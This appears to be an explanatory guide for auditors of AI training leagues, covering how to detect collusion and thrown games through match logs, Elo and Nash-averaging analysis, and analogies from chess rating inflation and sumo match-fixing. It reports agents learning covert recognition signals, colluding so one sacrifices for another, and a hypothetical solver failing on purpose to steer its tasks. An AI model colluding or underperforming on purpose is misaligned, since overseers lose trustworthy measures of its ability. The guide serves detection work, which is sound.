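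Southampton took the top three places in the version without errors. Its best entry scored 117,057 points, against 100,611 for the best outsider. Rogers and colleagues found that smaller teams could also win. In simulations with 18 outside players and one move in ten going wrong, a team of three won 86% of tournaments and a team of five won 96%. The leader played tit for tat against outsiders, a strategy that did only moderately well on its own.

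*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes Cosa Nostra, a rival team entered by Wolfgang Slany and Wolfgang Kienreich, in which "Hitmen" let a "Godfather" exploit them. The Godfather and each Hitman repeated a short identifying exchange every 8 to 26 moves, and the Godfather signalled when the next one was due, so an outsider was unlikely to pass as the Godfather for long. In 2005 the Godfather won the error-free league with the help of 20 Hitmen. Slany and Kienreich had also submitted more than 10,000 clones in 2004, but the organisers accepted only one. They entered more colluding programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, and the organisers apparently never noticed.

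Slany and Kienreich also nearly made a false accusation. In a 2005 league that allowed one program per team, a strategy called APavlov beat theirs by 1.2%. Two of the three lowest-scoring entries had kept cooperating with APavlov while it defected against them, which looked like a Hitman's behaviour. But those two entries had also cooperated with Slany and Kienreich's program, which the pair knew was playing alone. Both successful programs made moves intended to repair accidental breakdowns in cooperation, and those moves had probably triggered the two entries' behaviour by chance.

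Slany and Kienreich also proved that no program can detect collusion between every possible pair of strategies, even with access to their source code. Their proof constructs a strategy that starts colluding only if some other program eventually stops running. A perfect detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed no program can do. For an auditor, this proof is a less useful warning than the mistaken suspicion of APavlov, because a frozen agent in a game of limited length always finishes, and the auditor can run it many times.

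### Whether sacrifice survives selection

After a few days of press coverage of Southampton's win, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004) that the sacrificed programs gained nothing from the arrangement. He reasoned that a variant that recognised the leaders but defected against them would score better and replace the sacrificed programs, and the leaders would lose their advantage. He made an exception for relatives, as with sterile worker insects that help their kin reproduce.

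Sacrifice doesn't always leave a program with a low score, as the objection assumes. In the simulations with errors, the ordinary members of a five-program team averaged about 2.29 points per round, more than the best outsider's 2.22. They lost points to their leader but gained more by cooperating reliably with one another while errors disrupted everyone else. When Rogers and colleagues repeatedly removed the program with the lowest total score so far, teams of three or more won every time. In an evolutionary format, where higher-scoring programs got more copies, a team of five still won 94% of the time. In games without errors, sacrificed members generally did badly, and these formats were moderately effective against teams.

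Sacrifice can also survive when the helper's role isn't inherited. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, agree that Southampton's helpers would die out under ordinary evolution. They simulated players on a grid, where each site went to the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Every member of their group started as a leader and had a 70% chance of becoming a helper in each generation. The helpers kept dying, but copies of successful leaders kept turning into new helpers. Starting from 20% of the population, the group drove out each of six well-known strategies within 200 generations.

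Population-based training can meet this condition. Suppose it periodically overwrites the bottom four of 20 agents with copies of the top four, and four helpers have been losing to keep a leader near the top. If the helpers' weights differ from the leader's, copying removes the helpers. If all five have the same weights and help only in certain situations, such as when playing second, a copy of the leader can become a helper. Ordinary learning would still push each agent to stop helping, as Shalizi's variant does, so the outcome depends on whether copying spreads the habit faster than learning removes it. A league that keeps every checkpoint doesn't select against frozen helpers.

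### Signals that nobody programmed

Human programmers wrote the Southampton and Cosa Nostra signals, so an auditor also needs to know whether training can produce such signals. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) found that it can. They evolved small prisoner's dilemma strategies in a simulation that copied high scorers and removed players at random. They selected strategies by their chance of taking over the population, starting from half of its places. Two of the three evolved strategies developed an opening signal that nobody had coded. One cooperated twice and then defected, and went on cooperating only if its opponent had done the same. But the signals supported mutual cooperation, and neither player sacrificed its own score to raise the other's.

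*Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (Goodman, 2018) came closer to Southampton's arrangement. Two agents learned by reinforcement to play a short tournament against five fixed strategies. Only a tournament winner received a reward, which the two agents split. They learned to identify each other in the first two rounds, after which one mostly defected and the other cooperated with it regardless. Some agents from separate training runs could even collude without further training, because the runs had settled on similar signals. An auditor therefore can't rule out that two agents recognize each other just because they never trained together.

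Both experiments were designed to reward coordination. Knight and colleagues rewarded success among copies, while Goodman gave his two agents a joint reward and a scoring handicap that discouraged simpler ways of winning. His game was also small enough for the agents to try over 90% of the possible situations. Finding a signal in StarCraft would be far harder, and an odd opening there might lose the game. The risk is highest where agents share a reward or weights and can recognise each other with little effort or risk. Language models that exchange free text can easily recognise each other this way.

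### Training objectives that ask for bad play

Sometimes an agent plays badly because its reward encourages it to. Researchers may train one agent to lower another's score to expose the other agent's weaknesses. In a zero-sum game this is the same as trying to win, but in a cooperative game, where both players share a score, the easiest way to lower the other player's score is to ruin the game for both. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this *self-sabotage* in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

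In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together, one training method was meant to produce varied strategies by rewarding agents for scoring well with their own training partner and badly with others. The agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others, whom they kept from finishing dishes by standing in front of the plate dispenser. The scores alone seemed to show that the agents had found incompatible strategies, and an auditor who saw only the scores might have suspected a private arrangement between training partners.

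The proposed fix requires each agent's policy to be a best response to at least one policy the other player might use:

$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_m) \quad \text{subject to } \pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i}) \text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}$$

Here O is the adversarial objective, π is a policy and BR is the set of best responses. The constraint rules out blocking the dispenser, which isn't a best response to any sensible partner. With the constraint, agents trained for variety scored 240 with every partner, which suggests that this kitchen had little real variety to find. However, the constraint wouldn't exclude every thrown game, because a policy that loses only after a secret opening can still be a best response to an opponent that never plays that opening.

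Proposer-solver training, in which one role writes tasks and the other answers them, can reward both roles when the solver is wrong. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which the proposer writes a short program and the solver predicts its output. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy. If the solver's reward is its accuracy, the two rewards add up to 1 on average, so the roles are opposed. But some systems have no answer key and reward the solver for giving the same answer on repeated attempts. If the solver then gives the same wrong answer every time, both roles get a reward of 1.

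Training reached this outcome when no filter controlled which tasks it could use. Within about 200 steps, the solver's answers agreed with each other almost perfectly and were almost always wrong, and its accuracy on test problems fell from 14% to below 1%. When Pu and colleagues admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to 67% with the same rewards. They call the failure collapse, and nothing suggests that either role lost deliberately. One network played both roles, and agreeing on any answer was the easiest way to earn reward. Without the filter, training also failed when the solver's reward depended on correct answers, because the proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output was ambiguous.

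A solver could also gain from failing on purpose. Suppose it fails 60% of hard tasks and starts deliberately failing 90% of easy ones that it could solve. The proposer now earns 0.9 for an easy task and 0.6 for a hard one, so training makes it write more easy tasks. The solver can then answer them correctly and collect the reward. Because the solver gives up reward with each deliberate failure, this would require selection over longer periods or a model that plans ahead.

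### A checklist for the auditor

For each item below, the auditor should record who gains from a loss, what the agent gives up by losing, and how that gain could lead training to reinforce losing.

| What to examine | Question to answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Matchmaker | Do results change whom an agent meets? | A player's share of games collapses when it loses, and the league holds no older copy of it |
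| Thresholds | What happens when a win rate crosses each fixed line? | Winning brings a reset or harder opponents |
| Survival and copying | Which games decide who gets copied or overwritten? | Agents with the same weights can raise one another's rank |
| Stored checkpoints | Does anything remove or retrain a player that throws games? | Frozen players stay in the league indefinitely |
| Ratings | Does a better result always raise the player's own rating? | A volatility term, or easier games for low-rated agents |
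| Rewards | Do supposed opponents share any reward, or can both score highly in one game? | Joint payouts, or a reward for consistency without an answer key |
| Number of players | Can a player that can't win decide who does? | Helping another player costs nothing |
| Training objective | Does any term reward a low score? | Bonuses for playing badly with particular partners |
| Task selection | Can a solver's failures change the tasks it gets next? | The proposer earns more for easy tasks that the solver fails |
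| Recognition | Can an agent identify its opponent or learn the stakes? | Names, standings or free text in the input, or openings that cost little |

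## Recording matches and predicting honest results

A loss is suspicious only if an honest agent would probably have won. An auditor therefore needs a record of each game and a prediction of its result if both agents had tried to win. The difference between the actual and the predicted result is the *residual*. Leagues of honest agents also produce many large residuals, so much of the auditor's work is ruling out ordinary causes.

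### What to log

| Field | What to store | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The exact weights of both players, the agents they were copied from, and their last reset | Shows who really played |
| Seed | The random seed and the software version | Lets the auditor replay the game |
| Roles | Seat, side, map and starting position | Separates weak play from a bad seat |
| Reason for the pairing | The matchmaker's rule and the win rates it used | Reveals pairings that depend on earlier results |
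| Stakes | What the result could change, and what each agent could observe about this | Lets the auditor compare games with different stakes |
| Result | Win, loss or draw, and any crash or timeout | Keeps technical failures out of the statistics |
| Moves | The full sequence, including prompts and outputs for a language model | Allows a later search for blunders and signals |
| Value estimates | Each agent's predicted chance of winning after every move | Shows whether an agent gave up a game it expected to win |

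A match log should record each agent's version as well as its name, and note every change of version during a game. In AlphaStar's training, the machines running the games fetched new weights every ten seconds and a game lasted about ten minutes, so one game could involve dozens of versions of the same agent.

During training, AlphaStar computed value estimates from both players' observations. Such an estimate can include information that the agent didn't have, so a drop in it doesn't prove that the agent could detect that it was losing. Evaluation games may not produce value estimates at all, because, as Vinyals and colleagues point out, an agent doesn't need them after training.

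The reason for the pairing matters because matchmakers respond to chance results. Suppose C beats A in six of their first eight games by chance, and the matchmaker then schedules more games between them because C looks difficult. Those early losses led to the extra games, so they are poor evidence about the pairing. The auditor should test only the later games.

### Predicting a result from ratings

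The usual starting point is the Elo system. If A has rating r_A and B has rating r_B, the predicted score for A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{10^{r_A/400}}{10^{r_A/400}+10^{r_B/400}} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_A-r_B)/400}}$$

For a player with a 200-point lead, the Elo formula predicts a score of 1/(1 + 0.316), or 76%, counting a draw as half a win. The formula is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model, in which a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the two players' combined strength. A 200-point lead means being 3.16 times as strong as the opponent, so the chance of winning is 3.16/4.16, again 76%.

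Suppose A has that lead and scores only 60 points in 100 games. The residual is −16 percentage points. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is about 4.3 points, so the result is almost four standard errors below the expected score. That would be striking if the auditor had chosen the pair in advance, but a league of 900 players contains over 400,000 pairs, and dozens of them could show a gap this large by chance.

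After each game, Elo adjusts a player's rating by a fixed step multiplied by the residual. A player that keeps throwing games loses rating points until Elo predicts that it will lose. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proves that, if every pair plays equally often, ratings settle only when each player's total predicted score equals its total actual score. A player's negative residual against one opponent must then be offset by positive residuals against others.

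In a pool of five equally strong agents, A throws 80% of its games against D, so it wins 10% of them instead of 50%. Every other pair splits its games evenly. Fitting Elo to all the results lowers A's rating and raises D's. The model then predicts that A will win 34% of its games against D, so the residual is −24 percentage points, although throwing lowered A's win rate by 40. A also appears to overperform by 8 points against each of the three honest agents. If the auditor leaves the games between A and D out of the fit, the model rates the two as equals and the residual is the full −40 points.

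### Checking calibration and allowing for learning

Predictions are *calibrated* if events given a 76% chance happen about 76% of the time. To check this, the auditor fits the ratings on some games, predicts the rest, groups those games by predicted score, and compares the predicted and actual scores in each group. Suppose that in 1,000 games the favourites were predicted to score 75% on average but scored 68%. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so the 7-point gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and the ratings exaggerate the differences between players. Until the auditor corrects this, favourites across the league will seem to be throwing games.

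Good calibration overall can hide errors about particular pairs. In rock-paper-scissors, Elo gives all three strategies the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing. Each strategy does score 50% overall, so the predictions look perfectly calibrated, even though one strategy always wins in each pairing. The auditor should therefore also check calibration for each pair and each role.

Ratings also go out of date as agents learn. Suppose A and B were equal when the system last rated them, and B has since gained 100 rating points. A's expected score is now 36%, so an auditor who still expects 50% will find a residual of −14 percentage points even if both agents play honestly. In 1997 the Ratings Committee of the United States Chess Federation (USCF) reported the same problem in chess, where young players were improving faster than the rating system could follow. It introduced bonus points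 for unusually strong tournaments and larger adjustments for players with few games. Players couldn't earn the bonus in an event where they met the same opponent twice, which would also make it harder for two friends to arrange a bonus.

Checkpoints are the simplest agents to rate in a league because their weights don't change. Han and colleagues calculated that AlphaStar saved each main agent about every 12 hours, so for a game played between two saves, the auditor has to estimate the agent's rating from the checkpoints before and after it. When a game matters, the auditor can save the exact weights and replay the match-up several hundred times. This removes the effect of learning, but a frozen agent that throws games to a particular opponent will throw the replays too. The auditor therefore has to predict honest results from games against other opponents or games with different stakes.

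### A cycle that looks like collusion

Suppose three honest agents, A, B and C, play 1,000 games per pair. A beats B in 76% of games, B beats C in 76%, and C beats A in 64%.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Residual | Gap in rating points | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 76% | 54% | +22 | +200 | +33 | +167 |
| B against C | 76% | 54% | +22 | +200 | +33 | +167 |
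| C against A | 64% | 42% | +22 | +100 | −67 | +167 |

Elo rates A slightly above B and B slightly above C, so it predicts that A will beat C. A's losses to C then look suspicious. The results differ from this prediction by about 14 standard errors, and more games would only make the losses look more suspicious.

The last three columns split the payoff matrix into a ranking and a cycle. First, the auditor converts each win rate p into the rating gap that would produce it:

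$$a_{ij} = 400\log_{10}\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$$

Agent i's rating is its average gap over all n players, counting zero for itself:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j a_{ij}$$

Here A gets (0 + 200 − 100)/3, or 33 points, B gets 0 and C gets −33. The difference between two ratings is the ranking part, and the rest of a_ij is the cyclic part. Mathematicians call this split the *Hodge decomposition*, and every payoff matrix has exactly one. If the cyclic part is zero everywhere, Elo can reproduce all the win rates. In this example, the fitted Elo ratings are 28 points apart instead of 33, because Elo matches win rates instead of averaging gaps.

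In this example, the cyclic part is 167 points for every pair. But the table can't show whether the agents are honest. Suppose A is really 400 points stronger than C, with B halfway between them. A would beat C in 91% of honest games. If A threw 60% of its games against C, it would win 36%, and every number in the table would be the same. An auditor can use the split to find where a ranking fails, but needs other evidence to explain why.

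Cycles occur even between fixed programs with no incentive to collude. Balduzzi and colleagues compared Zen, a commercial Go program, with two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network. They fitted Elo ratings to eight programs, including these three.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
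| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from an extension that gives each player two more numbers, a and b, to describe its style:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The style terms change sign when the players swap places, so they can represent a cycle. Adding more pairs of style numbers improves the fit but can also hide thrown games. If A threw games only to D, the model could give style numbers to those two agents, keep everyone else's near zero, and absorb most of the thrown games into its prediction of honest play. The auditor should fit few style terms, test them on games the model hasn't seen, and check which agents they affect, because a real difference in style should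 usually show up against several opponents.

Chance also produces apparent cycles. With m players, the ranking part has m − 1 independent numbers and the cyclic part has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2, according to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024). For 20 agents, those counts are 19 and 171, so if all pairs are about equally noisy, roughly 90% of the random error ends up in the cyclic part. The auditor can estimate how much of an observed cycle is noise by simulating a league that follows the fitted ranking exactly, with the same number of games per pair, and measuring the cycles that appear.

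Elo can fail even when there is no cycle. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives an example with four players who fit a consistent ranking, yet Elo rates the third player above the second, even though the second beats the third. This happens because Elo assumes that rating gaps add up, so if A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, A must lead C by 400. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games tend to have a consistent order without satisfying this rule, and its method doesn't require the ranking part to be an Elo score.

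### Copies and Nash averaging

Copied agents distort ratings because an agent's average win rate depends on who else is in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of games. All three have the same average win rate. If the league then adds an exact copy of C, B looks strongest because it beats both copies, and A looks weakest because it loses to both, even though no agent plays differently. Balduzzi and colleagues warned that this could mislead population-based training that relies on Elo.

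The remedy, *Nash averaging*, uses an imaginary contest in which two captains each choose a mix of agents. A mix is in equilibrium if no other mix beats it on average. The method scores every agent against the equilibrium mix, or the most even one if there are several. In the example, the two copies of C share the weight that one C had, and all the agents again score the same.

Nash averaging corrects for copies but not for thrown games. In the worked example above, the equilibrium mix is 40% A, 20% B and 40% C, and all three agents score the same. If A had been throwing its games to C, honest results would have put the whole mix on A. Throwing would have moved C, the weakest player, into a tie for first. The mix can also jump when win rates change slightly, so a sudden change is weak evidence of throwing.

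*Nash clustering* applies the idea repeatedly. It sets aside the agents in the equilibrium mix, finds a new mix among the rest, and repeats until every agent is in a layer. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used this method on the results of human players grouped by rating and found a shape like a spinning top, with the largest layers at medium strength. If a league has the same shape, an auditor should expect more innocent cycles among its average agents than among its best.

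### Forgetting and loss of variety

An agent that stops practising against an old opponent may forget how to beat it. The payoff matrix then shows a strong agent losing to a much weaker checkpoint, much as it would if the agent were throwing those games. To check for this, the auditor can play the current agent against all its past checkpoints. If the agent has forgotten a skill, it should struggle against several checkpoints that use the same strategy, and its results against them should usually worsen over successive saves. A drop against one checkpoint but not its close neighbours needs more investigation.

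Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training. Agents that trained only against the latest versions reached high Elo ratings but forgot more than agents that also played old ones. The researchers also tracked the equilibrium mix over the whole league and found most of its weight on recent players. For example, player 40 joined the mix when the league created it on day 20 and dropped out five days later, once newer agents dominated it. Old players rarely returned to the mix, which suggests that the league wasn't cycling back to earlier strategies.

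When a league loses variety and its agents play alike, they split their matches about evenly, or mostly draw in a game where draws are common. An auditor might then suspect traded wins or arranged draws. Han and colleagues attributed the lack of variety in their first StarCraft league to too little exploration and to training on a single match-up. They restored variety partly by starting some exploiters from six networks that had each learned from a different set of human games.

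A simple measure of variety is the effective number of strategies:

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\right)$$

where q_k is the share of games that use strategy k. Four equally common openings give N = 4. If one opening accounts for 97% of games and the others for 1% each, N falls to 1.2. The auditor has to decide what counts as a separate strategy. Vinyals and colleagues counted the units each agent built, and found that exploiters tried new kinds of army much faster than main agents did.

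Counting strategies doesn't show whether the variety is useful. *Opponent Awareness at all levels of the Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Stack* (Hernandez, 2022) includes a measure called *relative population performance*, which compares two whole populations when each uses its best mix of agents against the other. A league full of odd but weak strategies would score badly.

Population-based training can also spread a fault by copying. Suppose eight agents have recently copied the same parent, and all eight lose to one exploiter that the rest of the league beats. They may have inherited the same weakness, even though the pattern looks like collusion to give the exploiter wins. An auditor can use the log of copying events to check whether the losses began when the copying did.

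### Ratings in a closed pool

Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every agent's rating in a league would change none of the predictions, so a rising average doesn't show that the agents are improving.

In basic Elo, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser gives up, but newcomers can still bring points into the pool. Suppose each newcomer starts at 1500, loses 100 points to the regular players, and leaves. After 50 newcomers, 20 regulars will have gained an average of 250 points each without getting any better. Players who deliberately lose to one another can also direct those points to whomever they choose.

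The best-known human case is the American chess player Claude Bloodgood, who organised rated tournaments inside a Virginia prison while serving a life sentence. Grinberg reports in *Killer Bloodgood* that his rating rose from 1873 in 1978 to 2712 in 1996, and that he played 3,174 games in 699 prison tournaments over about five years. The Mail & Guardian reported that the federation ranked him second in the country in 1996. Outside players who had faced him in the prison told Grinberg that he played more like a 1700.

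Critics alleged that other prisoners deliberately lost to newcomers to raise the newcomers' ratings, and that Bloodgood then took those points by beating the newcomers. He denied it and said he had warned the federation about inflation in closed pools. The ratings can't show whether the games were thrown. *Claude Frizzel Bloodgood*, a profile on a chess database, reports that he won over 91% of his games between 1993 and 1999. A 91% score implies a lead of about 400 points over the average opponent. If those opponents really played at about 1300, Bloodgood was a 1700 player who could have beaten these beginners honestly, and the pool's ratings were about 1,000 points too high.

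The federation knew of other ways to create points. It had set *floors* below which a player's rating couldn't fall, so when a player at the floor lost, the winner gained points but the loser lost none. In its February minutes, the USCF (1996) board complained that people were organising private tournaments around such players to raise particular people's ratings. It barred anyone from gaining points against a player at the floor in matches and round robins. *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings* (Lieberman, 1996) records that the federation's delegates reversed this rule that August and lowered the floors by 100 points instead. The delegates also excluded prison members' ratings from the top-50 lists and from invitations.

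Another proposal in the USCF (1996) agenda for that meeting was to treat a prison member's old rating as if it were based on a single game once that person became a regular member. An auditor of an AI league can do the same when an agent leaves a small group of training partners, so that its first games against outsiders quickly override the rating it earned within the group.

US Chess (2024) still checks for rating drift across its whole membership by tracking active players aged 35 to 45, whose skill should be fairly stable. It tries to hold ratings near their level at the end of 1997. A league can do better by tracking frozen programs, because their skill doesn't change at all.

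### Outside opponents

An outside opponent is a fixed player that never takes part in training. Suppose a league's main agent beat an outside opponent in 60% of games at the start of a month and has since gained 300 rating points. If the gain is real and carries over to that opponent, the agent should now win about 89% of games. If it still wins 60%, the rise may come from rating inflation, opponents throwing games, or skills that work only inside the league.

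DeepMind used several outside references for AlphaStar. It rated league players relative to one of StarCraft's built-in programs, whose rating it set to zero. It also held out a group of agents trained to follow particular human strategies, and the main agents improved steadily against them. It tested AlphaStar against people online too, using anonymous accounts and hiding each opponent's identity from the agent. It stopped one round of these tests after 50 games because the anonymity had failed.

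Han and colleagues also kept the built-in programs out of training. Their main agent beat the strongest program after five days and kept beating it until training ended on day 33. During that time, games against the program could still reveal a collapse in the agent's play, but they could no longer measure its progress. An auditor therefore needs outside opponents at several levels, including some that still beat the agent.

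An agent that does well inside the league and badly outside it may be receiving thrown games, and one that does the reverse may be throwing them. Either pattern may also have an innocent cause, such as the kinds of opponent the agent trained against, as with the Exploding Kittens agents. Outside games help most when the auditor chooses opponents whose style resembles the league's.

### Hidden answer keys

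For tasks with correct answers, a hidden answer key can replace the outside opponent. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used one to check a language model that trained on its own verdicts. The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each school mathematics question and judged them. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou kept the correct answers out of every prompt and update.

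After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 mathematics test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the model's true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the pass rate barely moved and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the inflated pass rate came from rewarding the judge's approval.

One model both answered and judged, so this wasn't a two-player game, and nothing suggests that the model meant to deceive anyone. But the pass rate worked like a rating in a closed pool. It rose because the answers became better at satisfying that kind of judge, and nothing inside the training loop could distinguish this from real improvement.

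Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. After training, a larger Qwen model accepted 77% of the wrong answers, a Llama model 57% and a Gemma model 92%. Requiring three judges from different model families to agree still let through 65%, averaged over three runs. When Zhou trained the model against all three judges together, a fourth judge not used in training accepted 85% of its wrong answers, up from 56%. Outside judges are therefore useful only if they make different mistakes from the judge used in training. For the same reason, a second league that started from the same weights would be a poor reference for checking the first.

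The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the model's error rate, because a judge can inflate the pass rate only by accepting wrong answers. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could do so, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 9 points. The effect also varied between runs, appearing in three out of five for a Gemma model trained in the same way.

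Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging did help. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write its own answer first. However, the judge has to be able to solve the problem. On programming tasks, answering first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of the smallest judge's own solutions were wrong.

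An answer key also has to stay out of training. If developers use it to choose which checkpoints to keep, they will favor agents that happen to do well on those questions, and the key will gradually stop being independent. Negotiation games have no answer key, so the auditor has to rely on fixed outside opponents.

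## Testing whether results shift with what is at stake

A large residual can come from a clash of styles, a forgotten skill or a cycle, but none of these should change just because more is at stake in one game than in another. If an agent wins more often against the same opponent, under the same rules, when it badly needs the win, the auditor has far fewer explanations to consider. Economists developed this comparison to look for match-fixing in sport. Their studies are only analogies for AI training, because they are about people, who get tired, take bribes and fear exposure. Confessions later supported one of their findings, but another, which was widely publicised, was probably a false alarm.

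### The eighth win in sumo

Japan's top sumo wrestlers fight 15 bouts in each of six tournaments a year. Those who win at least eight bouts in a tournament rise in the rankings, and the rest fall. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, calculated that the eighth win is worth about 11 places and any other win about three, with each place worth roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler with seven wins on the last day therefore stands to gain about $33,000 a year by winning, while an opponent who already has eight gives up only about $9,000 by losing, so both could profit from a deal.

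Duggan and Levitt collected over 64,000 wrestler-matches from January 1989 to January 2000, counting each bout once for each wrestler. If all wrestlers were equally strong, 19.6% would finish a tournament with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. The actual figures were 12.2% and 26.0%.

To find out where the extra wins came from, they compared bouts between the same two wrestlers. In simplified form, their regression is

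$$\text{Win}_{ijtd} = \beta\,\text{Bubble}_{ijtd} + \gamma\,\text{Rankdiff}_{ijt} + \alpha_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijtd}$$

Win is 1 if wrestler i beats wrestler j on day d of tournament t, and 0 if he loses. Bubble is 1 if only i is on the margin for an eighth win, −1 if only j is, and 0 if both or neither are. Rankdiff is the gap between their rankings, α is how often i usually beats j, and ε is chance. β, the number of interest, is the extra share of bouts that a wrestler wins when only he is on the margin. If i usually beats j 40% of the time and β is 0.25, he wins 65% of those bouts.

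On the last day, β was about 0.25, or 25 percentage points. It was about 15 points on day 14, 11 on day 13 and 5 on day 12, and it was indistinguishable from zero on day 11. Duggan and Levitt had expected β to grow over these days because each bout is more likely to decide a wrestler's record as the tournament nears its end. In an even match, fixing the bout raises the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so an excess of 25 points would mean that about half of these last-day bouts were fixed, if fixing explains all of it.

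### Extra effort or a thrown bout

A wrestler who needs a win might try harder, and the regression can't distinguish this from an opponent who loses on purpose. So Duggan and Levitt looked for patterns that extra effort wouldn't produce.

The first evidence comes from the next match between the same two wrestlers. A wrestler who had won a match he needed was about 8 percentage points less likely than usual to win the next one against that opponent, but his results were back to normal by the meeting after that. Wrestlers who had lost a match they needed showed no such drop. This pattern fits wrestlers returning a favor by losing later, and it is hard to see why extra effort in one match would make a wrestler unusually weak against the same opponent months afterward.

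The excess also disappeared in three tournaments held while the media were reporting match-fixing allegations. Publicity should make wrestlers more careful about fixing bouts, but it gives them no reason to try less hard for an eighth win. Three tournaments are a small sample, though, and the drop was statistically significant in only two of the three versions of the analysis.

Wrestlers live and train in groups called stables, and members of the same stable don't face each other. Duggan and Levitt looked at bouts between two stables in which one wrestler, from either stable, needed the win. When the wrestlers who needed to win did 10 percentage points better in the two stables' other bouts of this kind, the wrestler who needed the win was about 3 points more likely to get it. Duggan and Levitt took this as a sign that stables had agreements to help each other. If some stables were just better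 at winning important bouts, their wrestlers should also have been harder to beat when the other side needed the win.

The most direct evidence came from two former wrestlers, who had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the allegedly corrupt wrestlers met and only one needed the win, his win rate was 26 percentage points higher than usual. In bouts involving a wrestler named as honest, the wrestler who needed the win did not win significantly more often than usual, even though honest wrestlers want an eighth win too.

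Other results were weaker. The excess disappeared when the opponent was competing for a prize, but such an opponent would also try harder, so this fits both explanations. Duggan and Levitt expected more fixing between wrestlers who met often and less in the last year of a career, when there is little time to return a favour, but neither effect was statistically significant.

### Later results and the 2011 scandal

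In February 2011, police investigating illegal bets on baseball found text messages on sumo wrestlers' phones about fixed bouts. *Sumo event halted over bout-fixing* (McNeill, 2011) reports that two top-division wrestlers and a retired coach admitted throwing bouts for money, and that the sport's governing body cancelled its spring tournament. The broadcaster RNZ (2011) reported that three people admitted to fixing fights and trading wins. The governing body later sanctioned 23 people.

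Hori and Iwamoto (2013), in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, repeated the analysis on about 390,000 bouts, including those of the lower divisions. For top-level wrestlers below the four highest ranks, they found these excesses on the last day:

| Period | Excess wins (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| January 1989 to January 2000 | 27 | 2.3 |
| March 2000 to January 2011 | 11 | 2.5 |
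| May 2011 to July 2012 | 7 | 7.4 |

Hori and Iwamoto concluded that fixing had fallen to statistically undetectable levels after the scandal. But the last period covers only eight tournaments, and its margin of error runs from about −8 to +21 points, which includes both zero and the previous decade's 11 points. Hori and Iwamoto also point out that the test can't distinguish honest wrestling from better-hidden fixing.

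The sanctions allow another check. In the decade before the scandal, wrestlers who needed a win in the last three days won 4.5 percentage points more often than expected when neither wrestler in the bout was ever punished. When both were later punished, the excess was about 20 points. The results had therefore, on average, implicated the right people, although they couldn't prove that any particular bout was fixed.

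The lower divisions serve as a *placebo* test, because the suspected cause is missing there and the effect should be too. Wrestlers in these divisions have seven bouts, and the fourth win brings the same kind of jump in rank. Hori and Iwamoto found no excess of wins among those who needed that fourth win. These wrestlers have little money to buy a win, and they can't easily trade wins because they rarely meet the same opponent in the next tournament. If wanting promotion were enough to produce the excess, it should have appeared here as well, though wrestlers may also try less hard for smaller rewards.

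Most lower-division bouts pair wrestlers with identical records, so both need the win equally. An AI league could pair agents the same way before a selection deadline, so that fewer games match an agent with much to gain against one with little to lose.

Researchers disagree about why fixing in sumo declined after 2000. Dietl, Lang and Werner (2008), in *Corruption in Professional Sumo*, found that the extra value of the eighth win disappeared between 2000 and 2003 and then returned, and that signs of fixing came back between 2003 and 2006. This would be strong evidence that the reward causes the fixing. Hori and Iwamoto were unconvinced because they thought the eighth win's importance to wrestlers had hardly changed.

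### Point shaving in college basketball

In American sports betting, a bookmaker's *point spread* is the margin by which the stronger team is expected to win. If the spread is 14 points, a bet on the underdog pays out when the favourite wins by fewer than 14 or loses. Players on the favourite can therefore take a bribe to miss a few shots and keep the margin below 14, and still win the game. This is called *point shaving*.

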